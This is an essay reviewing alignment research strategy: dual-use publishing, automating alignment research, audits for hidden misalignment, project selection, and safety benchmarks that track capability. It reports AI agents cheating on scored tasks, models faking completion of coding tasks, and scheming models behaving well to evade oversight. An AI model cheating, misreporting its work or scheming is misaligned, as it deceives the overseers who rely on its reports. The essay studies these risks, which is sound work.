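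Guest and colleagues also warn of a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 units and benefit society as a whole by 20, while an accident would lose society 1,000, including 100 for the developer. The developer releases the system if the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 2 per cent. Alignment research that cuts the chance from 15 to 5 per cent therefore leads the developer to release the system, at an expected net loss to society of 30 units. Cutting it further to 1 per cent would produce an expected net gain of 10. A regulator who could block the release at 5 per cent would prevent the loss, so the value of the research depends partly on whether such a regulator exists.

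Extra training can also remove a model's safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of it made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen advises people to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere, and nearly always to prefer work that does the second. He admits that he can't see a complete path to success. His test also counts against work that only companies can apply, such as checking a model for hidden goals before its release, which might prevent a catastrophe while making the company stronger.

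Researchers have more control over whether they publish their work than over whether others use it. *A note about differential technological development* argues that unusual theoretical work is less likely than mainstream work to speed up AI, but could speed it up a lot. It adds that someone else would probably have found a mainstream result within months or a few years. A 1 per cent chance of bringing AI two years closer and a 50 per cent chance of bringing it two weeks closer each bring it about a week closer on average. The note therefore recommends that both kinds of researcher be careful about what they publish.

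Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some dual-use findings only with people working on safeguards. They acknowledge that this will often be a mistake, because outsiders can't check a secret result or build on it, as with MIRI's private programme. Secrecy makes most sense for a result that would clearly help build more capable systems and that few others are close to finding. If several companies are already close to finding it, withholding the paper mainly keeps the result from safety researchers outside those companies.

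## Preparing for AI systems to do the research

Many alignment researchers now plan to leave most of their work to AI systems, which they call automated alignment research. But MIRI argued in 2014 that people couldn't leave alignment theory to early AI systems.

People who want to make this preparation the field's main project expect AI systems to soon do alignment research as well as the best people, and much faster. They also assume that people will be able to trust these systems, or at least check their work, and that there will be time to use the results before somebody builds a system too capable to correct. If all this is right, people should now work mainly on making the first AI researchers trustworthy, because those systems will do most of the remaining research.

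The conclusion also requires that present work make the first AI systems that do research more trustworthy than companies would make them anyway, a premise people often leave unstated.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In his version, people first build AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product, a start-up's first product. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence unaided. People who could align a superintelligence unaided could therefore also build the MVP and finish the job with its help, while people who could build only the MVP would have no other way to align a superintelligence. He now thinks it was a mistake to ask how hard alignment is for people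 working alone.

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research. Somebody will therefore probably have a suitable system before a takeover, and the difficulty will be getting it to do the work safely. An alignment MVP doesn't require a handoff, which he defines as the point where people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. People could let the systems work without waiting for approval and step in only when they noticed a problem.

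### Judging the research or judging the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a manager can check every line of a program, or she can accept it because the programmer's last hundred programs worked. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and he expects the same for automated alignment research.

AI assistants can help people evaluate outputs, as in debate, but nobody knows how difficult the outputs can be before this help is no longer enough. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine that it would let average online gig workers judge new research in string theory. To evaluate the process that produces the outputs, people would test an AI system on problems where they can check its answers, and study whether its good work carries over to problems where they can't. This evidence is misleading if the system is scheming, meaning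 that it covertly has a goal of its own and behaves well only to get a chance to pursue it.

How much people need to trust the process depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds (the alignment examples here are only illustrations).

| Kind of research | What people ask of a result | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Did the score improve? | Make a model agree less often with users' false beliefs |
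| Normal science | Does the hypothesis fit the data, and does it predict anything new? | Find out how training on one narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Does it hold up when people think about it? | Decide what tests on today's models imply about far more capable ones |

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual subjects such as philosophy. Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research first, then use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. He takes some comfort that companies face similar problems in automating other work and so have a reason to solve them. But capabilities research has plenty of tasks where progress means raising a measurable score, so companies might automate it well before they can automate the conceptual parts of alignment, which is the order he most wants to avoid.

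### The bumpers plan

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a theory of change for making the first AI systems that do research trustworthy. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan assumes that ordinary training could well produce a misaligned system, that existing methods can still align an early human-level system in good conditions, and that nobody will soon have a theory that predicts whether a particular attempt will work. Its most important assumption is that some known technique could reveal dangerous misalignment before it caused irreversible harm.

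Under this plan, a developer trains a model and audits it at several stages with many different methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and changes something, repeating this until the warning signs stop. The developer then monitors the model in use. If training keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and explains as clearly as possible why alignment doesn't seem tractable. A model that passes these checks can help align more capable systems, for which Anthropic expects the plan to start failing.

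How reassuring is a clean audit? Suppose each attempt has a probability *q* of producing a misaligned model, and the audits miss a misaligned model with probability *m* but never reject an aligned one. The probability that a model is misaligned even though it passed is

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

If the audits miss 5 per cent of misaligned models, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is about 1 per cent when *q*, the share of attempts that produce a misaligned model, is a fifth, and 31 per cent when *q* is nine tenths. A developer whose first ten attempts all failed should suspect that *q* is high, and so should trust the eleventh model less even if it passes.

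The miss rate may also rise with each attempt, because retraining until a model passes tends to select models that the audits can't catch. Anthropic thinks that developers with excellent versions of all the proposed methods might retrain and audit again thousands of times without weakening the audits much, while those with only two or three methods might seriously weaken theirs after a handful of attempts. These estimates are judgements that the essay doesn't derive from data.

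As evidence that testing can detect misalignment, Anthropic says it had seen essentially no naturally arising misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would have recorded a case that every method missed. In one case, evaluators found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training. The plan mostly gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety because, Anthropic says, developers probably won't have them in time.

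### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied number-go-up research by giving AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents at a time worked on one failure, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on a single processor. The agents shared their scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method that significantly damaged general ability didn't count.

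The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that achieves 40 per cent of the possible improvement on one and 10 per cent on the other scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the other.

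For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every failure they also appeared in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues declined to call this a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation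 of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Researchers at the leading companies might have done better, given more time and stronger incentives.

The agents also did about as well in thirty runs without a human idea to start from as in thirty runs with one. But both groups began by reading human research, so this doesn't show that the agents could do without it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed the same approach, which built on a paper already published by human researchers.

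In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to what the plan requires, because developers will have to use older models to help align each new one. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. The result is promising but provides little evidence about alignment in general.

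The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But this figure includes only the cheating that their monitor found, and they warn that an agent that pursued a high score more persistently could cheat in worse ways.

### Two questions without one

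Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to normal science. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the agents' work. One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and further credit for experiments.

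The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But they rejected promising ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

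More feedback didn't help. An AI reviewer pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to change the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their AI model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median predicted chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent, so the rejections weren't a great surprise, but most of the collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering.

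Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model can't explain why the agents did so much worse here. More likely, these agents did worse because they had no score they could use to see which ideas were working. Neither study tested conceptual research, where feedback is even worse.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of its models didn't mention this. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures research judgement, since AI could write all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment.

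### Honest mistakes that add up

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing research could mislead people even if they have no hidden goals. The concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors in judging, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe. If developers train AI on human approval of such work, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

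Combining results is also difficult. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and then receives ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that they provide no evidence if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 9 per cent. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would make the evidence look overwhelming but would hardly lower that probability.

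Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse with AI researchers than with people, because copies of one model share training data and biases and can produce far more papers than people can read. Human scientists make systematic mistakes too, but later experiments usually correct them. In alignment, the correction might come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

They also cite developers' own tests of honesty on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 claimed in 29 per cent of samples to have finished a task that it hadn't. People can still catch most such errors, but it is unclear whether they could catch similar ones in an argument about what a safety experiment means.

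One response is to train AI on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't fix that. Another response is to break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check, as in debate. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods don't include a way to combine the parts when the errors in them are correlated.

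### How much time speed can save

AI researchers would be fast. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of the AI safety non-profit, suggests that systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. This matters most for research with long serial depth, which extra people can't speed up. But some steps take calendar time whoever does them, such as training a large model or observing how it behaves over weeks of work. If a project needs *s* years of sequential research at human speed, a fraction *f* of it can't go any faster, and the rest goes *k* times faster, it takes

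s × (f + (1 − f)/k) years.

With s = 25 and k = 30, the project takes ten months if all of it speeds up, but more than five and a half years if a fifth of it can't be sped up. Nobody has measured *f* for alignment. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

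Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to a shortage of time or computing power. People have to provide both, so he thinks it is very important to slow down work on capabilities. Redwood Research also says that buying more time would be much better than relying on AI in a rush. Someone who accepts the case for automating alignment research therefore still has a reason to support a slowdown.

### Whether to speed up the skills that alignment needs

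If people have to hand over safety work to AI in a hurry, Redwood Research recommends using systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They would still need to be good at messy conceptual research and at making decisions with poor feedback, and companies may neglect these skills. Greenblatt and Stastny would therefore try to improve them ahead of general capabilities, so that AI can take over all safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

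Suppose AI could fully automate safety research in 24 months and would reach a dangerous milestone in 30. A project that brings the first date forward by 6 months and the second by 3 lengthens the gap between them from 6 months to 9. This helps anyone relying on AI to do the research, but a 28-month project carried out by humans would no longer finish in time. Campaigns for a pause, and efforts to build technology that lets countries verify one, would also have three months less.

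Opponents of this strategy also doubt that people can speed up the useful skills without speeding up capabilities research. Poor judgement and unreliable reasoning about questions with no answer key hold back capabilities research too. Narrow improvements have had wider effects before. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics, and prompting models to think step by step began as a simple trick and led to a new generation of reasoning models. Supporters can't easily claim both that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies have neglected it and that companies would gain little from improving it.

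The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues support the opponents. The agents gave up on good ideas too early and misjudged what counted as evidence, both on a question about tabular data and on one close to alignment. A technique that fixed these faults would probably help with both kinds of research. To show otherwise, supporters would need a method that makes models better at, say, philosophy without changing their results on open-ended capabilities research.

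The opponents also argue that the main limit is honesty rather than skill. More capable models will probably acquire the skill anyway, but nobody yet knows how to make models reliably honest, and an expert nobody can trust is of little use. They would therefore rather work on trustworthiness directly. Greenblatt and Stastny don't really answer this, because they assume for most of their post that people have dealt with scheming separately. But the same experiments support Redwood Research on this point. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data went against them, but still did bad research. At least in that setting, they lacked skill more than honesty. This could change as the agents become more skilled and their mistakes become harder to spot.

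### Human work that keeps its value

At 30 times the speed of a human researcher, an AI system could repeat two years of that person's work in 24 days. If nobody needs the result before such systems exist, and they can be trusted to find it, doing the work now saves less than a month. Work done now keeps more of its value if people need the result before they can rely on AI, or if AI can't speed the work up.

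Ways of checking research pass this test whether AI researchers lack skill or trustworthiness. Developers need to know when the AIs have become skilled enough in the first case, and need to find the faults in the second. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a finished research project up to some point, then comparing how they continue it with what the human team did. They also suggest using questions that experts can judge but novices can't. If a new method of checking helps novices reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts judge work that is beyond them. AI reviewers need testing too. Those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues recognised two bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

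The two views differ most on work with long serial depth. Redwood Research thinks purely intellectual work of this kind loses much of its value after a successful handoff to AI, unless the handoff depends on it. Long experiments keep more of their value because AI can't shorten the wait. Opponents of acceleration put more weight on slow human research and the years it needs, which is partly why they don't want to bring the deadline forward.

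Conceptual groundwork matters under both views, but for different purposes. Improving AI's conceptual skills requires good training examples, and Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts to provide feedback. Someone who thinks trust is the limit needs people to work out what evidence would justify relying on an AI researcher at all. She would also worry that a large public collection of excellent conceptual reasoning could train the next generation of capabilities researchers. She could keep some of it unpublished and test AI systems on it, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their two papers. Ordinary human research, including its notes and dead ends, could be useful for such tests even when AI could have produced the same result.

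## Whether an agenda moves efficiently

An agenda can be on the right path and still move too slowly to matter. The first section defined efficiency as how much the chance of finding the result, P(R), rises for each year and each million spent. That definition leaves out the value of learning that a path doesn't work. Learning this lowers P(R), but it frees people to do something better. A fuller definition of efficiency is progress towards the needed result, or knowledge of whether the path leads there, per unit of time and money.

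The number of papers a team publishes is a poor measure of how efficiently its agenda moves. Suppose two teams each have $2 million a year for the same four-year agenda, and the agenda's central assumption is false. One team publishes six papers on parts that don't depend on the assumption and discovers that it is false only at the end. The other tests the assumption first, learns after three months that it is false, and publishes a short note, saving nearly four years and $7.5 million.

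Researchers don't always gain this kind of knowledge from failure. When MIRI gave up its 2017 programme, Soares couldn't say why it had failed, so MIRI learned that it should stop but not what anyone should do differently.

### Doing the most revealing step first

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described a project as a series of actions that each take time and provide information. Researchers like to begin with the parts they already know how to do, but if a harder part then proves impossible, they have usually wasted the early work. Steinhardt recommended starting with whichever step is most informative per unit of time.

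For a project with two steps, A and B, that must both succeed, the rule follows from a short calculation. Let t_A be the time that A takes and p_A its chance of success, and define t_B and p_B in the same way. Assume that the team learns whether a step has worked only on finishing it. If the team starts with A, it always spends t_A, and it goes on to B only if A succeeds. Its expected time is

t_A + p_A × t_B

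Starting with B takes t_B + p_B × t_A on average. Starting with A is therefore quicker when

t_A + p_A × t_B < t_B + p_B × t_A

Collecting the terms gives t_A × (1 − p_B) < t_B × (1 − p_A), and dividing both sides by t_A × t_B gives

(1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B

So the team should start with the step that has the higher chance of failure per month.

Suppose a project needs both A and B to succeed, and the team stops if the first one it tries fails. A takes 1 month and has a 30 per cent chance of success, while B takes 6 months and has an 80 per cent chance. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 months on average, and starting with B takes 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 months. The chance that both succeed is 24 per cent in either order, so a team that tried one such project after another would need about 12 months per success if it always started with A, and about 28 if it always started with B.

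The calculation changes if a team can notice failure partway through a step. Steinhardt also considered the case where failure is equally likely to appear at any moment, which makes a step's failure rate −ln(p)/t. In his example, an easy task takes half an hour and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The easy task should come first if failures appear only at the end, because its chance of failure is 0.2 per hour against 0.15 for the hard task. If failures can appear at any time, the rates are about 0.21 and 0.23, so the hard task should come first. When the options are this close, the order hardly matters. In the example with A and B, the ratios differ by a factor of 21, so the team could be badly wrong about its chances and still choose correctly.

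A team can often save time by running a quick test of a step before completing it. If a week's trial exposed every case in which A was going to fail, the average time for the project would fall from 2.8 months to about 2.35, even though successful projects would take a week longer. A team can also use a stand-in for one part of a plan to test the rest. Suppose it wants to build a detector for lies inside a language model and then retrain the model until it stops lying. It could first train a small model to lie on certain questions, so that the team already knows which answers are lies, and see whether retraining with this perfect information makes the model honest. If that fails, the plan is unlikely to work with a real detector.

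A failed experiment usually rules out much less than researchers think. Suppose an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that one in ten attempts at a sound approach succeeds. One failed attempt lowers the chance that it is sound to 47 per cent, and ten independent failures lower it to 26 per cent. An explanation of why every version must fail would rule out the approach immediately. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches that were all failing for the same reason, although he had the data to see this within a couple of weeks.

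The rule for ordering steps can fail when the team learns something from one step that helps with the other. Starting with B could be better if the team learned how to do A from it, but in the example this would have to raise A's chance of success from 30 per cent to more than 73 per cent. With three or more steps, one result can change the odds for all the remaining steps, so the team has to reconsider the order as it goes. The rule also assumes that an unfinished project is worthless. If B produced a tool that others could use whether or not A worked, and the tool was worth more than about seven months of the team's time, the team should start with B.

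Steinhardt offered his own experience as evidence. He had made little progress for over a year before he adopted this method, and afterwards he finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledged that other changes had helped too, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed.

### How researchers say they choose

In the interview *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Ethan Perez of Anthropic described two ways of choosing projects. He either starts with a problem and looks for an approach (top-down), or notices that a technique seems to work and pursues it, sometimes figuring out what it is good for during the project (bottom-up). He often spends a day on experiments, writes up the results with a short motivation, and asks colleagues whether to continue. The most useful criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if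 it were extremely successful.

Perez considers it a warning sign if each round of experiments takes more than a day, because he then can't run one overnight and see the result in the morning. He is also wary if the first experiment needs a month of preparation. He allows exceptions for very good ideas, and thought RLHF might have been one, since its first experiment plausibly took many months of skilled work.

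Perez says the reason to leave a project is usually that something else looks better. A project that makes some progress, but not fast enough, can take up a lot of time because continuing always seems useful. Perez was paying a contractor to write tests for undesirable tendencies in language models, such as a desire for power, and each batch took about a week. He spent a weekend trying to get language models to write the tests instead, and ended up with hundreds. After that he had no doubt which of his projects to continue. He doesn't recommend that junior researchers run two projects at once, because keeping up with each takes so much work, but they can still talk to people about alternatives.

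New alignment researchers commonly get advice similar to Perez's. They are told to look for feedback in the first week, to use existing models where possible because training new ones slows experiments down, to check that they can imagine a result that would change their minds, and to prefer projects they could easily abandon. The main difference is over the theory of change. Much of this advice is to have a believable story of how the project would reduce the risk before starting work, whereas Perez is often willing to develop one along the way. He worries more about people who spend one to three months reading criticisms of every idea and become too discouraged to try any.

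One reader of the interview thought this approach would produce mediocre projects. The reader argued that if a researcher picks what is quick, easy and already under discussion, somebody else would probably have done something similar, so the counterfactual impact is close to zero. Perez replied that some promising agendas have hardly anyone working on them, and that one fast team can double the good work being done on one. He conceded that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether alignment research is short of ideas or short of people to execute them. Perez also limits his advice for conceptual work, where he doesn't expect experiments to help much. He credits one of his better-known projects, on hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training, partly to a week that a colleague spent just thinking about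 what to demonstrate.

None of this advice comes with data on outcomes. *Leveling Up*, a collection for junior researchers, consists mostly of pieces by the same author, and its compiler describes the contents as cherry-picked. People who give advice have usually succeeded, and we rarely hear from those who followed the same rules and failed. A training programme could start to fix this by having its researchers score every project they consider against a checklist, including those they reject, and checking after three years which scores predicted outcomes.

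Other sciences have somewhat better evidence. *Exploit or Explore?* modelled how scientific labs divide their resources between projects, and estimated that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had never explored uncertain options. This supports spending some effort on finding out what works. But while output and citations may be a tolerable measure of progress in an established science, they are a doubtful one in alignment, where the field could produce many well-cited papers on research directions that don't help.

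### Which benchmarks track general capability

A model may score better on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. This can limit how well benchmarks measure progress in alignment, even though their fixed tasks and scores seem to make them independent of anyone's opinion. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often better safety scores come just from greater capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

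They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and standardised each test so that all had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

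| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising ordinary moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, race or gender | 0.33 |
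| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that a computer has optimised | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues considered a safety benchmark's correlation with capability low if it was below 0.4. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the math sections of two American college admission tests, which are meant to measure the same thing. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. They concluded that researchers should report this correlation for every new safety benchmark and work on problems that greater capability alone won't solve.

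Even the choice of formula can decide what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is better when lower, and in its simplest form is the sum of two parts:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the left part measures calibration. A model that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 99 per cent sure but right only 95 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of about 0.05 because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy in chat models had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

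The method has limits, some of which came up in the online discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the study. One reader pointed out that more capable models usually come out later, when companies may also have learned to do more safety training. The correlation could then reflect the history of the industry and be weak evidence about the benchmark. A researcher could also lower the correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations might not hold for future models and called them a practical starting point. He thought the method made most sense for models that developers had trained in similar ways.

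A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random noise would also have a correlation near zero. Research that uses a benchmark can still be worthwhile when the correlation is high. For example, researchers test debate on hard science questions from GPQA, another benchmark that tracked capability closely. The relevant result is how much more often a judge finds the right answer with debaters than without them. A more capable model may answer more of the questions, but that doesn't show whether debate helps the judge.

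To measure a technique, researchers need to compare the same model with and without it, and repeat the comparison on later models. If the technique adds 5 points to today's model's score and nothing to next year's, more capable models have made it unnecessary, at least for what the benchmark covers. If it still adds 5 points, it does something that capability alone doesn't. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons, because others soon start quoting the raw score. One bias benchmark includes unambiguous questions only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind still presented results on the unambiguous ones as a measure of safety.

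### What newer benchmarks have found

Research from 2026 gives no single answer on whether safety improves with capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which good behaviour had a downside, such as having to admit a mistake or disappoint a user. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, including honesty, accepting correction and not sabotaging long tasks. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in scores. For the 19 models with a score on Epoch's capabilities index, the correlation between that factor and capability was 0.72, so capability can account for about half of the variation in this measure of alignment (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

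This doesn't show that capability makes models behave better. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the common factor could arise because developers train for all these behaviours in similar ways. One of OpenAI's open models came seventh, well ahead of most other open models, which suggests that a developer's effort matters. An AI judge's scores agreed well with people's, but the judge and the people mostly disagreed about which faults a model had shown, so the scoring is good enough for ranking models but not for working out what to fix.

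*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in models released in 2024 and 2025. More capable models did better on ordinary customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40 models. The two studies measured capability differently and tested different behaviours, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Together, though, they don't support a simple claim that alignment rises or falls with capability.

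Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether developers can use one safety benchmark in place of another. They found that developers can't, because three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, where models read records of what an AI agent did and label them safe or unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to finish the task.

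R-Judge has a stranger flaw. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that labelled everything unsafe would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested. The model o3-mini correctly labelled 97 per cent of the safe records but had an F1 of only 0.70. A team that trained a model to raise its F1 might simply make it label more records unsafe.

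Small samples can also mislead researchers. When the study covered seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between clearing harmless records in R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A researcher who stopped at seven models could have spent a year trying to explain a trade-off that didn't appear in the larger sample.

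Even a sound benchmark does not fully measure actual harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is and how often the situation arises. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content. Requests of the second kind were nearly three times as common in real conversations, so out of every 100,000 queries of all kinds, the model would comply with roughly 7 requests for hateful or toxic content and 1 about self-harm. Comparing the harm would also require deciding how much worse one failure is than the other.

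*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also offers some encouraging evidence. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general capability gains would predict, and that several widely cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks. The review interprets the corrections as a sign that the field is maturing. That is fair, but researchers who had chosen their projects based on the uncorrected scores can't recover the time they spent.

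### When quick feedback misleads

Researchers who want quick feedback will tend to choose problems that are easy to measure. Steinhardt's rule can make this worse if people apply it mechanically. Suppose a technique has a 60 per cent chance of failing to carry over to far more capable systems, and that finding out takes five years. Its chance of failure per month is 0.01, so a team following the rule would leave this question until almost last, even though it may decide whether the project matters. This order makes sense if the team has no faster way to find out. But a team that does the quick steps first can easily forget that the slow question is still unanswered.

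The same thing can happen to a whole field. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for known risks that their designers had specified in advance, while two looked for wholly unforeseen ones. They say that current benchmarks mostly use prompts "optimized for ease of measurement". Suppose a researcher can remove 5 per cent of an easily measured risk in a year, or 1 per cent of a risk that is ten times as large but hard to measure. Working on the larger risk would remove twice as much risk in total, even though her results would look only a fifth as good.

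People who favour quick feedback can reply that a team with slow feedback can fail for a long time without noticing. With four years left, a team that learns once a year whether it is on course has only three chances to change direction. It may also grow attached to an idea that a good test would have ruled out in a week. This is a strong reply to anyone who defends a slow agenda by its importance alone, since a team can work badly on an important problem.

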